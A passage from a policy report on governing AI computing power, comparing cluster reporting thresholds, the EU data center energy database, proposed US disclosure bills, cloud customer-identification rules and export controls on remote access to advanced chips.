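Biden's order set a fixed number and told the Secretary of Commerce to update it "as needed on a regular basis", after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. The Bureau expected later updates to limit how many more companies would have to report, which suggests it was considering a higher threshold. But it never raised the threshold from 10²⁰, and its proposal only refined the definition. Sastry and colleagues recommend a review at least once a year, and the number of reportable sites has grown fast enough since 2024 to justify that.

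A fixed threshold lets owners know in advance whether they will have to report, but the caseload grows even if the threshold stays the same. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) makes this point about training thresholds. It projects that by the end of 2028, 81 models will have exceeded 10²⁶ operations and 165 will have exceeded the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, with more added each year than the year before. It warns that the workload could strain the agencies responsible.

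Indexing raises or lowers the threshold by a formula set in advance, so officials don't have to act, but it depends on a good forecast and a good starting point. Had Biden's order indexed its threshold of 10²⁰ OP/s to Pilz and colleagues' growth rate of 2.5 times a year, the threshold would now be about 1.7 × 10²¹ OP/s. Only Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene would exceed it on an 8-bit count, and no site would on a 16-bit count. At Epoch AI's rate of 3.3 times a year, no site would exceed the threshold on either count. The order set its threshold near or above the capacity of the largest cluster at the time, and indexing would have kept it there.

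Heim and Koessler also describe tying a training threshold to the largest model at any given time, for instance at a tenth of its training operations. The same idea works for clusters. Pilz and colleagues used a version of it for their dataset, including any system that had at least 1% of the leading system's performance when it began operating. A relative threshold needs no forecast, but it makes one company's duties depend on what another company builds. Meta Prometheus was the largest site at the end of May 2026, with 760,000 H100-equivalents, so a threshold at a tenth of the leader would have been 76,000. Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, with 80,000, would have had to report. Colossus 2 would since have raised the threshold to 147,500, and Papillion would have dropped off the register even though it had not shrunk. Judging each system when it opens, as Pilz and colleagues do, avoids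 this because a site that has once qualified stays on the list.

A government could also require reports on a set number of clusters, such as the 20 largest. The workload would then not grow, but owners can't tell where their clusters rank without knowing the size of everyone else's. The government would first have to collect basic figures from a larger group, so a ranking is better suited to choosing which registered owners should answer further questions.

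The methods would produce very different registers today:

| Threshold, counted at 8 bits | Level in December 2026, in H100-equivalents | Who would report |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10²⁰ OP/s | 50,500 | about 40 known sites, probably many more |
| 10²⁰ in October 2023, rising 2.5 times a year | about 860,000 | 2 sites |
| A tenth of the largest site | 147,500 | about 25 known sites |
| A hundredth of the largest site | 14,750 | probably hundreds of sites |
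| The 20 largest sites | about 130,000 in June 2026 | 20 sites |
| Scher and colleagues' line | 16 | possibly tens of thousands of owners |

### A line at 16 chips

Scher and colleagues' threshold is more than three thousand times lower than Biden's because it has a different purpose. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. They propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, which fit in two standard servers, cost about $500,000 in 2025. A single server with eight B200s exceeds the limit.

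The same arithmetic shows why they set the limit so low. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, or two and a half at 8 bits. Training DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would take them twenty years at 16 bits. An owner who stays below the limit therefore could not practically break the ban with that hardware alone. A cluster just under Biden's threshold, by contrast, could perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. The limit does less to enforce the approval requirement, since 16 H100s can reach 10²² operations in 18 days.

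Such a low threshold would cover university departments, hospitals and small companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold most AI capacity, but by Epoch AI's figures, everyone else still held roughly 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That would be enough for nearly 290,000 clusters of 16. The real number must be far smaller, because specialised cloud companies own much of this capacity in large blocks, but it could easily be in the tens of thousands. Scher and colleagues also describe a staged version, in which the threshold starts at 100,000 H100-equivalents and falls over time. The first stage would be close to Biden's threshold on a 16-bit count, and governments would have time to build an inspectorate before they had to deal with small owners.

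Registration alone costs much less than monitoring. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a census, based partly on chipmakers' records, of chips that companies bought before manufacturers could build verification devices into them. It argues for a comparatively low threshold because a registry costs little to run and would make it much easier for governments to add oversight later if some of the chips proved more dangerous than expected. It also expects high coverage, because a few multinational companies hold the vast majority of data center chips. The census would then cover most computing capacity but could still miss many owners, since small owners would be the hardest to find and the least likely to have heard of the rule.

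The burden on small owners would depend on what they had to report. An owner with three servers could give a name, an address and a number of chips in a few minutes. The Bureau's process of notices, questions and quarterly affirmations would make no sense for an owner that small.

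## Disclosure triggered by electricity use

No American law now requires companies to report computing clusters, but the electricity and water that data centers use give governments another reason to collect reports from them. The European Union has required such reports since 2024, and several bills in Congress would do the same. Most large AI sites are big enough to fall under these rules, so an AI regulator might learn a good deal from a register that an energy department had already built.

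### The European database

The EU's reporting requirement comes from its Energy Efficiency Directive, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. The requirement applies to any data center whose computing, storage and network equipment has a combined nominal demand of at least 500 kilowatts, not counting cooling. Roughly 390 H100s reach that level, so the threshold is more than a hundred times lower than the one in Biden's order.

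Operators report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year. They give the site's owner and operator, municipality, opening month, installed power, floor area, energy and water consumption, and data traffic. They also report server capacity, but this figure probably reveals little about a site's AI chips. It comes from SERT, a benchmark for general-purpose servers, and an operator can look up the score by the part number of a server's main processor, which is separate from the AI chips.

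The reports are also slow. A site that opened in January 2026 will not appear until May 2027. If a site expands during the year, the operator reports a weighted average, so one that grew from 100 to 300 megawatts on 1 July would appear in the database at about 200 megawatts.

Many operators have not reported. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) counted 770 reports for the first year from an estimated 2,199 data centers, or 35%. It had no usable data from six countries. In Ireland, a major location for American cloud companies, 18 of an estimated 123 sites reported. In Germany, 335 of 456 did, perhaps because German law sets a lower threshold of 300 kilowatts. Only 608 of the 770 sites that reported exceed the EU threshold of 500 kilowatts, and nobody knows how many of the 2,199 do, so the true compliance rate is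 uncertain.

Some of the figures are also implausible. The average site reported 17,075 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, but that equipment drew an average of only about 1,760 kilowatts over the year. The median site's figures are much more consistent, with an average load of about half its installed power. A few operators probably entered their installed power in the wrong unit, which the study also gives as a possible explanation for other figures in the data.

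The public sees only totals and averages for each country and for the EU. The top size category is anything above 10 megawatts, so a site as big as Colossus 2 would share a category with one a hundredth of its size. The regulation withholds averages for any type or size of data center with fewer than three sites, but sets no minimum for national totals. Malta had one reporting site, so on a literal reading Malta's total would reveal that site's power, energy and water use.

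Officials can see much more. The Commission has access to every report, and each member state has access to those from its own territory. The AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, is part of the Commission. The regulation doesn't reserve access for the Commission's energy department, though operators could object that they supplied the data for a sustainability rating, not for AI oversight.

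On 21 September 2026 the Commission published a new rating scheme that would give individual sites a sustainability label. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the first labels should appear in 2027, after two months in which the European Parliament and the Council could object. The labels would make some information about individual sites public but would not help much with estimating their computing power. In *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026), the Uptime Institute criticised the draft scheme for ignoring the efficiency of the computing equipment.

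### Bills in the United States

Representative Eugene Vindman, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Data Center Oversight Act on 29 October 2026. Edwards (2026) reports in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* that the bill would have the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, collect and publish information on existing and proposed data centers. Operators would also have to disclose whether a site's owners had signed nondisclosure agreements with public officials. Missing, incomplete or misleading reports could bring fines of up to $1 million a day, the same maximum as in the senators' 2024 bill on covered data centers.

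Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán, both House Democrats, wrote a bill specifically about AI. The Senate version, the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026*, applies to sites of more than 50 megawatts that train, run or deploy AI models. It combines adjacent or "otherwise connected" sites, so an owner couldn't avoid reporting by dividing a 90-megawatt facility between two neighbouring buildings. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could fine an operator whose report was more than six months late, and would set the amount.

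Senator Mark Warner's bill has a lower threshold of 25 megawatts and covers data centers of every kind. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), new sites would have to file estimates at least 180 days before they open. This advance notice is much more useful to an overseer than the EU's timetable. The bill would also void contract terms that prevent landlords, utilities and others from disclosing the required facts. It sets fines of up to $100,000 a day but does not specify which federal agency would collect them.

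| | Trigger | Who reports, and to whom | Main content | Public access | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | 500 kW of installed equipment | operator, to the EU database, yearly | owner, operator, location, power, energy, water | totals and averages only | in force |
| Data Center Oversight Act (H.R. 10950) | existing and proposed data centers | operator, to the Energy Information Administration | ownership, energy, water, costs passed to utility customers | yes | introduced in October |
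| Beyer and Barragán's bill (H.R. 9183, S. 4727) | more than 50 MW, used for AI | operator, to the EPA, yearly | energy, water, pollution, electronic waste | yes, except confidential business information | introduced in June |
| Warner's bill (S. 5054) | 25 MW or more, any use | operator, to the Energy Department and the EPA, before opening and then yearly | electricity, water, backup power, land use | yes | introduced in July |

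None of the three American bills is likely to pass before this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again. The bills may do better next year, when Democrats take control of the House. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) expects mandatory reporting to be debated in the Energy and Commerce Committee, of which Barragán is a member. Members of both parties already vote for bills on electricity costs. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill that would have state regulators consider charging data centers above 100 megawatts for the grid upgrades they need, but the bill then stalled in the Senate.

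State legislators have proposed reporting duties too. Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting* includes a California bill from January 2026, AB 1577, which would have the state's Energy Commission set up a reporting process for data center owners.

### From megawatts to chips

To compare these thresholds with Biden's, one needs to know how much power an AI chip uses in practice. Nvidia's specifications give a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, or about 1.28 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server's processors, memory and fans. Cooling and electrical losses add about 10% at an efficient site, which makes 1.4 kilowatts. As a check, Pilz and colleagues estimated that Colossus 1 needed about 300 megawatts for its 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts each. So

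number of H100s = site power ÷ 1.4 kW = 50,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 36,000.

Warner's 25 megawatts would power about 18,000 H100s. Reaching Biden's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second takes 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, which need about 140 megawatts, or 50,500 at 8-bit precision, which need about 71 megawatts. A 50-megawatt threshold would therefore have been stricter than Biden's at either precision when the H100 was the standard chip.

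Newer chips do more with the same power. CoreWeave's Norwegian site needs about 0.83 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and Colossus 2 almost the same, 0.84.

### How the two kinds of threshold age

A site's computing capacity is its power multiplied by its efficiency, the number of operations per second it gets from each watt. As efficiency rises, a fixed threshold in operations per second applies to sites that use less and less power. A fixed threshold in megawatts has the opposite problem, because sites below it can have more and more computing capacity.

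| | Site with H100s | Site with B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Power needed for 10²⁰ OP/s at 8 bits | 71 MW | 42 MW |
| Capacity of a 50 MW site | 36,000 H100-equivalents | 60,000 H100-equivalents |
| Time for a 50 MW site to perform 10²⁶ operations | about 82 days | about 49 days |

The times assume 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilization and a B200 that, like the H100, runs half as fast at 16 bits as at 8. If computing speed is counted at 8 bits instead, the two thresholds have already crossed. A copy of the Norwegian site in the United States would count as a large cluster under Biden's definition but would be too small for Beyer and Barragán's bill to cover.

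Pilz and colleagues also found that each year the leading systems' power needs doubled and their performance grew 2.5 times, which implies that efficiency improves by about 25% a year. At that rate, efficiency would triple in five years, and a 50-megawatt site could then have about 180,000 H100-equivalents without its owner having to report anything. That is nearly as many as Colossus 1 had when it was the world's leading system. By then, a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would apply to sites of about 14 megawatts.

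A fixed threshold in megawatts is in effect a computing threshold that rises as chips become more efficient. It rises far more slowly than the largest clusters grow. Fifty megawatts was about a sixth of Colossus 1's power and is 4% of Colossus 2's. A government could therefore use a megawatt threshold for years to find the likely sources of the most capable systems, but not to track a particular dangerous ability, because that ability takes less power each year.

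A threshold in megawatts is also easier to apply, because the owner doesn't have to decide whether to count 8-bit or 16-bit operations and the electricity company has a meter. However, a site's power can mean what it has reserved from the grid, what its equipment could draw, or what it actually draws. SOMO's *EU's data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power* cites research by the think tank Leitmotiv, which found that Dutch data centers use only about a third of the grid capacity they reserve. An official who used reserved power to estimate how many chips a site has could overestimate its computing threefold.

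### Chips, tenants and workloads

Even with an exact power figure, the official can't estimate a site's computing capacity well without knowing what chips it has. Fifty megawatts would supply about 9,500 H100-equivalents with the slow H20 chips at Alibaba's Zhangbei site, compared with 60,000 with the B200s at the Norwegian site. A building full of ordinary web servers could draw as much power without containing any AI chips.

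Beyer and Barragán's bill comes closest to solving this problem. It would require the EPA to write guidelines for reporting both electricity capacity and "performance per watt". Multiplying the two gives computing capacity, but the result would be useful only if the agency defined performance as arithmetic operations at a stated precision. A simpler requirement, which the EU's form lacks, would be to list each type of chip and how many the site has.

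The EU's form records whether a site has customers, since the operator must classify it as an enterprise, colocation or co-hosting data center. An enterprise site serves only the company that runs it, so an official can identify the user. At a colocation site, customers install their own servers, and at a co-hosting site they use the operator's. In either case, the operator doesn't have to name its customers. The regulation also lets colocation operators collect energy data from their customers through an anonymous system. A European version of the Abilene site would probably be listed in the database under Oracle's name, with no mention of OpenAI.

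Officials couldn't determine what a site's machines are doing from the information reported under any of these rules. Beyer and Barragán's bill covers only sites used for AI, so a report under it would rule out a pure web-hosting facility, but the bill treats training and inference alike. Warner's bill would deny a tax break to data centers that use at least 20% of the facility for AI, unless they meet a green-building standard. Owners who claimed the tax break without meeting the standard would have to decide whether they were below 20%, but the bill doesn't explain how to calculate the share. Officials can't distinguish training from inference using an annual energy total either, though a detailed record of power use over time may offer clues.

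### Secrecy and security

The EU's confidentiality rule came from industry. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, found that Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed identical articles making all data on individual sites confidential. The Commission adopted the text almost word for word. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, Microsoft was concerned that campaign groups could obtain the raw data through access-to-information requests. The companies argue that the data is commercially sensitive, and some of it may be. A competitor who knew a site's installed power and annual energy use could estimate how much of its capacity was idle.

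Kristina Irion, an information law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, told Schmidt and Joyner that officials should judge such claims case by case instead of presuming everything is secret. Other lawyers said the blanket rule conflicts with the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. In May 2026, members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the rule, but WeMove Europe's campaign page *Write to MEPs* (2026) says the new rating scheme keeps it.

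Security is a stronger reason to withhold some details. Warner's bill would make public each site's backup power capacity and fuel storage, which could help a saboteur. An AI overseer has little use for those facts, and a government could keep them confidential while publishing each site's owner and total power. Official power figures would help an attacker little more than the estimates private researchers already publish.

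An AI regulator that can read the reports doesn't need them to be public, but publishing them would let researchers and local residents catch errors, such as a site reported at ten times its real power. According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, the Commission internally believes that operators might stop reporting if their data became public. That could happen, but about two-thirds of Europe's estimated data centers sent no usable report in the first year, even with a guarantee of confidentiality. The Commission would probably get more reports by enforcing the duty to report than by keeping the data secret.

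## Identifying the customers of cloud providers

An official who finds Oracle's Abilene site on a register still has to ask Oracle who uses it. Oracle knows because it bills the customer, OpenAI. Customer identification rules require cloud providers to establish who their customers are and keep a record of it. Banks have had a similar duty, usually called know-your-customer (KYC), for decades. If cloud providers also recorded how much computing each customer rents and reported it to the government, officials could identify the customers behind most of the country's rented capacity, whatever they used it for.

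The US government has worked on such a duty since 2021, but only for foreign customers, and at first for reasons unrelated to AI.

### From hackers to AI developers

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, directing the Commerce Department to require American providers of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), the legal term for rented computing, to verify and record the identity of their foreign customers. The order was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, launched attacks from them and moved on before investigators could trace them.

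The department took three years to propose a rule. In the meantime, Biden's 2023 order directed the department to cover AI as well. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, and foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to verify their own customers' identities.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), published on 29 January, covers both assignments. Its penalties come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law for dealing with foreign threats, which helps explain why the rule does not apply to American customers.

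### What the rule asks of a provider

Identification has five steps:

1. Before opening an account, the provider finds out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, a term that includes foreigners who are in the United States. A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it. If all of them are US persons, the rule does not apply to the account.
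2. The provider collects the name, address, email address, phone number and payment details of each foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner, and the places from which they will use the service. It also records the internet address and time of each login.
3. The provider verifies these details with documents, by other means, or both. It chooses which documents to accept.
4. If it can't form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is, it follows its own written procedure for refusing, restricting or closing the account.
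5. It keeps the records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it, and rechecks the information periodically.

Suppose a company registered in Delaware wants to rent 5,000 chips, and three founders living in Singapore own 30% each. The company is a US person but the founders are not, so the provider has to identify them. If five founders owned 20% each, none would meet the ownership test. The provider would have to work out who controls the company, which is harder to establish from documents.

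Each year the provider would send the department a description of its checks, its number of customers, a list of its foreign resellers and details of the foreign accounts it had failed to verify. It would keep customers' identities in its own files until investigators asked for them. This arrangement suits a police inquiry that starts from a suspicious server, but it's of little use to an official trying to find out who is using the largest clusters. The required records also don't include how much computing each customer rents.

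The rule covers resellers in some detail, because customers could easily hide behind a foreign company that rents American servers and sublets them. American resellers count as providers and have the same duties. An American provider must ensure that each foreign reseller has a written identification programme, and must give the department a copy within ten days of a request. A provider that knows a reseller has not fixed a problem has 30 days to end the relationship. The rule is less clear about companies that rent from a reseller and sublet in turn. Its definition of a foreign reseller is broad enough to include them, but the American provider has no contract with them and may not know they exist.

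### The report on AI training

The rule's AI provision requires providers to report to the department when they have "knowledge" of a transaction that results, or could result, in a foreign person training a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

| | Identification | Training report |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | opening an account of any size | training a large model of the specified kind |
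| What the government receives | a yearly account of the provider's checks | the customer's identity and facts about the training run |
| Deadline | checks before the account opens | 15 days after the transaction, or after the provider learns of it |
| Provider with an approved programme against abuse | can be exempt | not exempt |

The department borrowed its definition of knowledge from the export control regulations, under which knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if a company ignored facts it had or deliberately avoided learning them. A provider that rents 50,000 networked chips to a foreign AI developer therefore can't protect itself by not asking what they are for, but it doesn't have to inspect every customer's work.

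In one of the rule's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits. The investor has to report the deal if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use those credits to train a large model. In another example, a training run starts out too small to qualify, and the duty to report begins when changes along the way give the provider reason to think that the finished model will qualify. If a provider keeps its machines in someone else's building, the provider has to report the run, and the building's owner does not.

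A foreign reseller has 15 days to report to its American provider, which must pass on the report within 30 days of the transaction. The report gives the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of AI chip and the customer's security practices, including any theft of model weights in the past four years. It does not have to include the cluster's location or the number of chips the customer is using, so an official with a register of clusters would have to ask the provider which cluster the report was about.

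The department left the exact size of a reportable model to later "interpretive rules". Under the provisional test in Biden's order, a model was reportable if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster that met the order's definition of a large one. A training run spread over several smaller clusters would not have met that test, even if it used more than 10²⁶ operations in total.

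Whether a provider must file a training report depends on how the customer uses the computing power, but the duty to identify the customer does not. The rule defines training broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, so reinforcement learning and distillation should both count. Inference does not count. A foreign company could rent 50,000 chips to run an existing model that searches for security flaws around the clock, and the provider would not have to file a training report, although this use is much closer to a cyberattack than training is. The provider would still have to know who the company was, unless the department had exempted it.

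That exemption is a weakness for AI oversight. A provider could avoid the identification duty by showing that it was good at detecting and preventing abuse. The largest cloud companies would have been best placed to show this, and they also have most of the computing power that an AI regulator would want to know about.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that cloud providers investigate only customers, American or foreign, whose total computing reached a threshold. The threshold would initially be the number of operations used to train a model like GPT-4. Providers would identify these customers' directors and beneficial owners, ask what the computing was for, watch for changes in use, and report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. A customer on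 a US trade blacklist would match, and so might one with unclear funding or one asking for far more computing than current leading models need.

Providers can measure this threshold from their bills, because they charge by the chip-hour. An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. GPT-4's training took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations by Epoch AI's estimate, so

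chip-hours = 2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (1.4 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 14 million,

which is about 6,500 H100s for three months. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, so that the provider can finish its checks before the customer gets there. A customer that reached the threshold without passing them would lose access.

The scheme needs a time limit or a definition of a project, since a company that rented 500 H100s for ordinary work would also pass 14 million chip-hours after about three years. But chip-hours count the same whether the customer is training a model or running one, which is a useful property that the paper gives little attention. Egan and Heim leave inference outside their scope, yet a provider that added up chip-hours would notice a customer doing a great deal of inference just as quickly. To exclude such customers, the provider would have to find out what each customer was doing,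 which is more work and more intrusive than counting everyone. A scheme that didn't distinguish training from inference would be simpler and would depend less on how developers make models capable.

Heim, Fist and colleagues extended the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) by treating cloud providers as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. In their account, a provider can secure the models on its machines, keep records for the government, verify what customers are doing, and enforce the rules by withdrawing service. Record keeping is the least demanding of these roles, and the US proposals mostly go no further. Verification depends on how well providers can recognise workloads from the outside. Enforcement creates a conflict of interest, because a provider that has built a billion-dollar site for one tenant has a strong financial incentive to keep it running.

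Banks have the same conflict, and their history, as Egan and Heim describe it, is not encouraging. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Banking also has institutions that cloud computing lacks, including FinCEN, a specialised Treasury agency, and an international body that sets common standards and publicly lists countries that don't meet them.

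Egan and Heim expected a new federal registry of companies' beneficial owners to make it easier to find out who owns a shell company, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. Banks still collect ownership information themselves, though FinCEN proposed three changes to those requirements in November, including one to how often banks must collect it, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). A cloud provider can ask a customer for the documents the customer gave its bank, but the provider will often have no official record to compare them with.

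### Is the trigger arbitrary?

Both the training report and Egan and Heim's scheme apply only from a set number of operations upward, and a critic can fairly ask why that number was chosen. Nothing changes in a model when its training passes 10²⁶ operations. Small specialised models can already help with hacking or designing toxic molecules, as Egan and Heim acknowledge, while a much larger model might be harmless. The department's proposal was especially open to this objection because it defined the models it covered by their usefulness for cyberattacks but left officials to choose the technical test later.

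Egan and Heim answered that being above the threshold only means a customer should get a closer look, not that the customer is dangerous. They also expected very few customers to be near the threshold. Most would rent far less computing than a frontier developer and a few would rent far more, so moving the threshold somewhat would hardly change which customers were above it.

The argument that the threshold is a filter still holds. The argument about the gap was stronger in 2023, since more models pass any fixed training threshold each year and some will fall just below any line. A threshold on the amount of computing a customer rents avoids part of the criticism because it isn't meant to measure what a model can do. It would still be arbitrary, as a speed limit is, but the government would use it only to learn who the largest computing users are.

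### Customers the schemes miss

**American customers.** Under the proposed rule, the government would not have learned that OpenAI uses Abilene or that Anthropic uses Colossus 1. Once a provider had established that a customer and its owners were US persons, it would not even have had to keep the evidence. This makes sense for catching foreign hackers, but most of the AI developers that rent very large American clusters are American. Egan and Heim's scheme would include these developers. A company that uses its own machines, as Google does, has no provider to identify it, and Egan and Heim suggest that such companies might have to keep similar records on themselves.

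**Customers of foreign providers.** The rule applies only to US providers and, like the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal on clusters, does not mention their subsidiaries incorporated abroad. A Malaysian company that owns its Nvidia chips and rents them out has no duties under the rule unless it resells an American service. Egan and Heim worried that strict US rules would push privacy-minded customers towards such companies, and suggested that the United States could use its control over chip exports to get other countries to adopt similar rules.

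A developer could stay under a reporting threshold by splitting its order, for example by renting 2,000 chips from each of four providers. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, people similarly began making several smaller ones, a practice called structuring that Congress made a crime. Providers could detect split orders by comparing customer lists using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names they have in common without revealing the others. They would first need clear advice that antitrust law allows this. It would be easier to have every provider report its large customers to one agency, which could add up the totals for each beneficial owner. Splitting is inconvenient for one big training run because the chips need fast links between them. It is much less inconvenient for inference, so it will probably become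 more attractive as inference grows.

**Customers who buy access to a model.** The rule covers services on which customers can run software they choose. Someone who rents a server to run a freely available model is therefore a customer, but someone who pays OpenAI for answers from its model is not, even if the answers take just as much computing. The cloud provider deals only with OpenAI. This is a reasonable limit for a hardware rule, because OpenAI decides what the machines run and knows who its own customers are. But it means the "user" in a hardware report will normally be the company operating the model, not the people who use the model.

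### Privacy and cost

The proposed rule covers accounts of any size and expressly includes free trials. A student in Brazil who tried out a small virtual server would have had to supply the same details as a company renting a whole data center. The rule requires providers to secure the records with encryption or other measures, but a collection of home addresses, payment details and login times for millions of foreigners would still attract thieves.

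Egan and Heim's scheme is far less intrusive because it affects only a few very large customers and uses billing data that providers already have. They stress that providers would not need to see customers' code or data, and some providers sell "confidential" computing that makes it technically impossible for them to look. Without this access, providers would find it hard to verify a customer's stated purpose.

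Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. The cost is high largely because banks have to check so many ordinary customers. A cloud deal worth tens of millions of dollars already involves sales staff, contracts and a credit check, so identifying the customer properly adds little cost. For AI oversight, it would make sense to exempt small accounts and include large American ones, the reverse of what the department proposed.

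### Export controls on rented chips

Neither part of the department's rule appears to have taken effect. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and there is no sign that the department has finished it since. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which had instructed the department to require the training report. The revocation did not affect Trump's own 2021 order, under which the department could presumably still complete the identification duty.

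Instead, the government has approached cloud customers through its controls on chip exports to China, which had a large gap until last month. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not consider cloud computing services to be exports (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), so a Chinese company could generally rent chips in Malaysia that it wasn't allowed to buy. In May the Bureau confirmed that selling advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies requires a licence (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*, 2026), but the subsidiaries could still rent them. In August a US agency was trying to map how Chinese AI companies rent Nvidia chips overseas (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026), a practice that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had already drawn attention to. The agency could have learned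 much of this from the providers' customer records.

The House of Representatives tried to close the gap in January 2026 by passing the Remote Access Security Act, 369 to 22. In the debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga summed up the case for the bill: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." The bill would let the Bureau regulate a foreign person's use of controlled hardware over a network when that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It would not itself require anyone to identify customers; the Bureau would have to write those rules.

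Republican Dave McCormick and Democrat Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version the previous month, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, argues that this version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The Senate had not voted by 30 July, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) gave the legislation a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defense bill. It does not seem to have passed since, and it will lapse in early January if the Senate doesn't act.

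The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data center if the exporter knows that the site will supply "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a site takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence then. Sites that already had such customers when the rule took effect must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future chip purchases.

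Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure weights a chip's speed by bit length, as Scher and colleagues' measure does. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, roughly a hundredth of Biden's threshold for clusters. That many H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

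Such a low threshold makes sense because the control doesn't depend on a training run. The Bureau says it is concerned about computing power for "training or running" advanced models, so a Chinese company that rents chips only for inference is covered too. The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. To use the exception, a data center has to know something about its customer's workload as well as the customer's identity.

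Data center operators must also investigate whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. That can be difficult, as with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials have investigated over suspected links to China. Morrison Foerster notes that the threshold applies to the combined computing power of data centers that are networked to work as one system. A customer could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected companies without any of them needing a licence.

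The November rule comes closest of any rule now in force to customer identification for AI computing, but it produces only licence applications about certain foreign customers, not a general record of who rents what. It also appears to miss Chinese customers of data centers in the United States, because selling a chip to a site in Virginia is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Bureau power over those customers, since its definition depends on where the user is, not where the chip went. The public can comment on the interim rule until 19 January 2027.

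## Checking who holds the chips and where

Ownership reports, customer records and licence applications depend on companies telling the truth. An owner can leave a cluster off the form, or keep reporting chips at an address after moving them. To catch this, officials need evidence that doesn't come from the owner. They can study aerial or satellite images, trace chips through sales and customs records, send inspectors, time a signal to the chips and back to estimate their location, or pay insiders for information.

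Investigators and journalists have tried several of these methods on Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that acquired billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. They still don't agree on where all the chips are.

### Satellite images and permits

Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers dataset, the best-developed public record of large sites, draws on satellite images, permits and company announcements. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building sets a rough upper limit on the power the machines inside can draw.

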